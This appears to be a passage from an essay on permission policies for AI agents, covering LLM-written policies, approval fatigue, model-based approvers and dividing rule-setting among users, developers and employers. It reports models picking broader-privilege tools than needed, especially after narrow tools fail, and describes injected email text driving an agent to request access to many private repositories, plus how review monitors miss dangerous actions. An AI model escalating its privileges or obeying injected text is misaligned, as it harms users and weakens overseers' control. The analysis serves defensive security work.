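A model that writes policies also has to recognize when a less powerful tool is enough. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on this in 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all do the job, three with limited privileges and three with broader ones. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that can search the whole workspace, including email.

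Six of the 11 models used a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios, even though a narrower one would have worked. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Policy writers may therefore avoid much of this problem by choosing the model carefully.

Most of GPT-5.2's lapses came after a narrow tool failed. Yang and colleagues made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for instance with a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios. It switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. The researchers count a switch as a mistake unless the agent has tried all three narrow tools. That seems strict, since a person might also give up after two errors.

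The models in these scenarios chose tools but didn't write policies. The result could still matter for Progent, because a refusal from the checker is also a failed call. If an agent then tries a more powerful tool, the policy would apply to that call too, but a policy model with the same tendency might propose expanding the policy when the task doesn't need it.

### The circularity objection

It seems odd to let a language model write the rules if it can't be trusted to follow them. In Progent's main tests, GPT-4o ran the agent and also wrote the policies that restricted it. Mellafe Zuvic calls this kind of design circular, because the text that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the policy that should stop it. He argues that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even when someone prepares the policy in advance.

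This rule would exclude Conseca and Progent's task policies. Taken literally, it would also exclude AWS's option to describe a rule in plain English and have software draft the Cedar version, even if a security expert checked the draft. That seems too strict, because an attacker who controls an email can't influence a policy that a model drafted last month from the company's handbook. The objection is much stronger against Progent's updates, which a model writes after reading the email.

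A policy can be wrong even if no attacker has touched it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can prove a model will write the intended policy, because the intention exists only in ordinary language. A proof would need a precise statement of what the user wants, and writing that statement is the model's task.

One option is to have a separate model write the policy. This prevents a hijacked agent from setting its own limits, provided the policy model hasn't read the same hostile text. A second copy of the agent's model is enough for this, but a different model might also avoid some shared mistakes. For this reason, Mostofa and colleagues had one group of models write the policies and another write the tests. But both groups read the same documents, so they could still misunderstand them in the same way.

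Another reply is to check the policy with a solver. AWS already uses Cedar's mathematical analysis while developers write policies. However, a solver can only compare a policy with a standard that someone supplies. Progent compares each update with the current policy, but there is nothing to compare the first policy with.

Zhou and colleagues show how useful a solver can be when there is a standard to check a policy against. When they told their small model which checks its policy had failed and gave it examples of requests it handled wrongly, its success rate rose from 42.9% to 64.0%. Telling it only that the policy had failed raised the rate by two points. Software also wrote the checks, and the researchers acknowledge that the solver can't show whether those checks match the written requirement. A company could reduce this problem by having people write a few important checks, such as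 "no payments outside business hours," and applying them to every policy a model writes.

Templates limit what a model can get wrong. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, every policy has to fit a schema that the service generates from the agent's list of tools. The schema should catch rules that refer to a nonexistent tool or misspell an argument, but it can't catch a rule that uses the right argument with the wrong limit, like the $500 refund.

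The remaining answer is human review, since a person can notice that a rule doesn't reflect what the company wants, which a solver can't do unless it is told what the company wants. But the payment rule with the faulty network exception looks reasonable, and a reviewer could easily approve it. Testing in log-only mode would show where a policy would block ordinary work, but it would be less likely to reveal a policy that is too loose, because ordinary users have no reason to attempt the payment the rule should forbid.

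### What a 93% approval rate implies

Progent's guarantee of monotonic confinement also depends on review, since an approver can accept any expansion. Critics of such systems often doubt that people will read the requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

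That figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post that gives no sample size, period or method. In August, Anthropic gave a higher figure of 97%. Neither figure shows how many approvals were mistakes, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also have approved 97% of the commands.

Anthropic's August post has better evidence, from a study that hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task without telling them what was being measured. Partway through, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

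Anthropic used this study to promote auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that people are poor reviewers. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. But the drop over time is what one would expect from approval fatigue, and manual review would look reliable only if many of the testers behaved very differently on their own projects.

For Progent, this means the theorem could hold while protecting the user very little, because each malicious request she approves would be a valid step in the proof. Suppose a user refuses 17% of malicious requests, the better of the two rates in the study. If an attacker gets two such requests to her and she judges each one independently, there is a 97% chance that she approves at least one (1 − 0.17²).

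The outlook is somewhat better than this calculation suggests. Progent's low attack success rate on AgentDojo was measured with every expansion approved, so careless approval wouldn't undo it. Expansions were also only 6% of policy updates, so users should see fewer prompts than they do in a coding agent that asks about every command.

Users may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as thinking the plan wouldn't work. Even so, asking a user to approve the permissions for a whole task might get a more considered answer than asking about one tool at a time.

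Parkinson and colleagues make a similar suggestion. In their worked example, hostile text tells an agent to copy private code, and the agent requests access to one private repository after another. Once the agent has used up a fixed allowance, the system combines its further requests into a single question about 22 private repositories. A user who had only asked for a summary of reported issues would probably find that suspicious. Parkinson and colleagues also recommend that the system write the explanation from facts it can trust, such as the original task and the permissions requested, because an attacker may control what the agent says. Nobody has yet tested these ideas with users.

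A language model could also be the approver. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so hostile text in an email can't reach it directly. The reviewing model is much like DRIFT's validator, and a similar model could review Progent's expansions.

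Such a model would still make mistakes. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real use, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Deciding what a vague request authorizes is also the hardest part of writing the policy, so a model approver would still have to make that judgment, though it may do so more consistently than a tired person.

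### Who should write which rules

Approval is easier to get right if users have fewer decisions to make. The table lists several other people who know things that belong in a policy.

| Who | What they know | What they may not know | Rules they could set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | What she wants done today and whom she deals with | What each tool can do | Recipients and actions for the current task |
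| The agent's developer | What the tools and their arguments do | The employer's rules and today's request | Conditions on arguments, and bans on tools the agent never needs |
| The employer | Which staff may see which data, and how much they may spend | The details of each task | Prohibitions and limits that apply to all staff |
| The online service | What each operation does to its data | Why the agent is making the call | Permission scopes |

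No single party can write the whole policy. An employer can limit refunds to $500, but only someone who knows the refund tool can say whether it takes amounts in dollars or cents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a user may ask for something that the organization running the agent prohibits, and that the organization may offer tools that a particular user isn't allowed to use. The agent often can't resolve these conflicts itself. According to *SudoBench* (2026), current software for running agents doesn't give the model information about which users and environments have authorization.

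A sensible arrangement is to let the parties whose knowledge stays valid longer set the outer limits. The service defines its scopes, the employer adds prohibitions, and the developer restricts the arguments. A policy model can then write narrower rules for each request, and the user approves or rejects only expansions within those limits. Progent's generic and task policies already support most of this. Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar split, in which the agent's owner sets the maximum permissions it may ever hold and the organization's security team forbids certain combinations. One such rule would stop an agent from having untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out in the same session.

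The limits also make a careless approval less harmful. If the employer has prohibited payments to accounts outside its list of suppliers, a payment to a thief's account stays blocked even if a user clicks "approve". The employer then has to keep the list up to date so that the agent can pay new suppliers. That is tedious, but an accounts department probably does it already.

Someone who uses an agent at home has no employer or security team to set these limits. She depends on the developer's defaults, the scopes that services publish and her own attention. A bank could help by offering a permission that lets an agent pay only the payees she has already saved. She would then have to approve any new payee through the bank itself, where text in an email can't control what the request contains.
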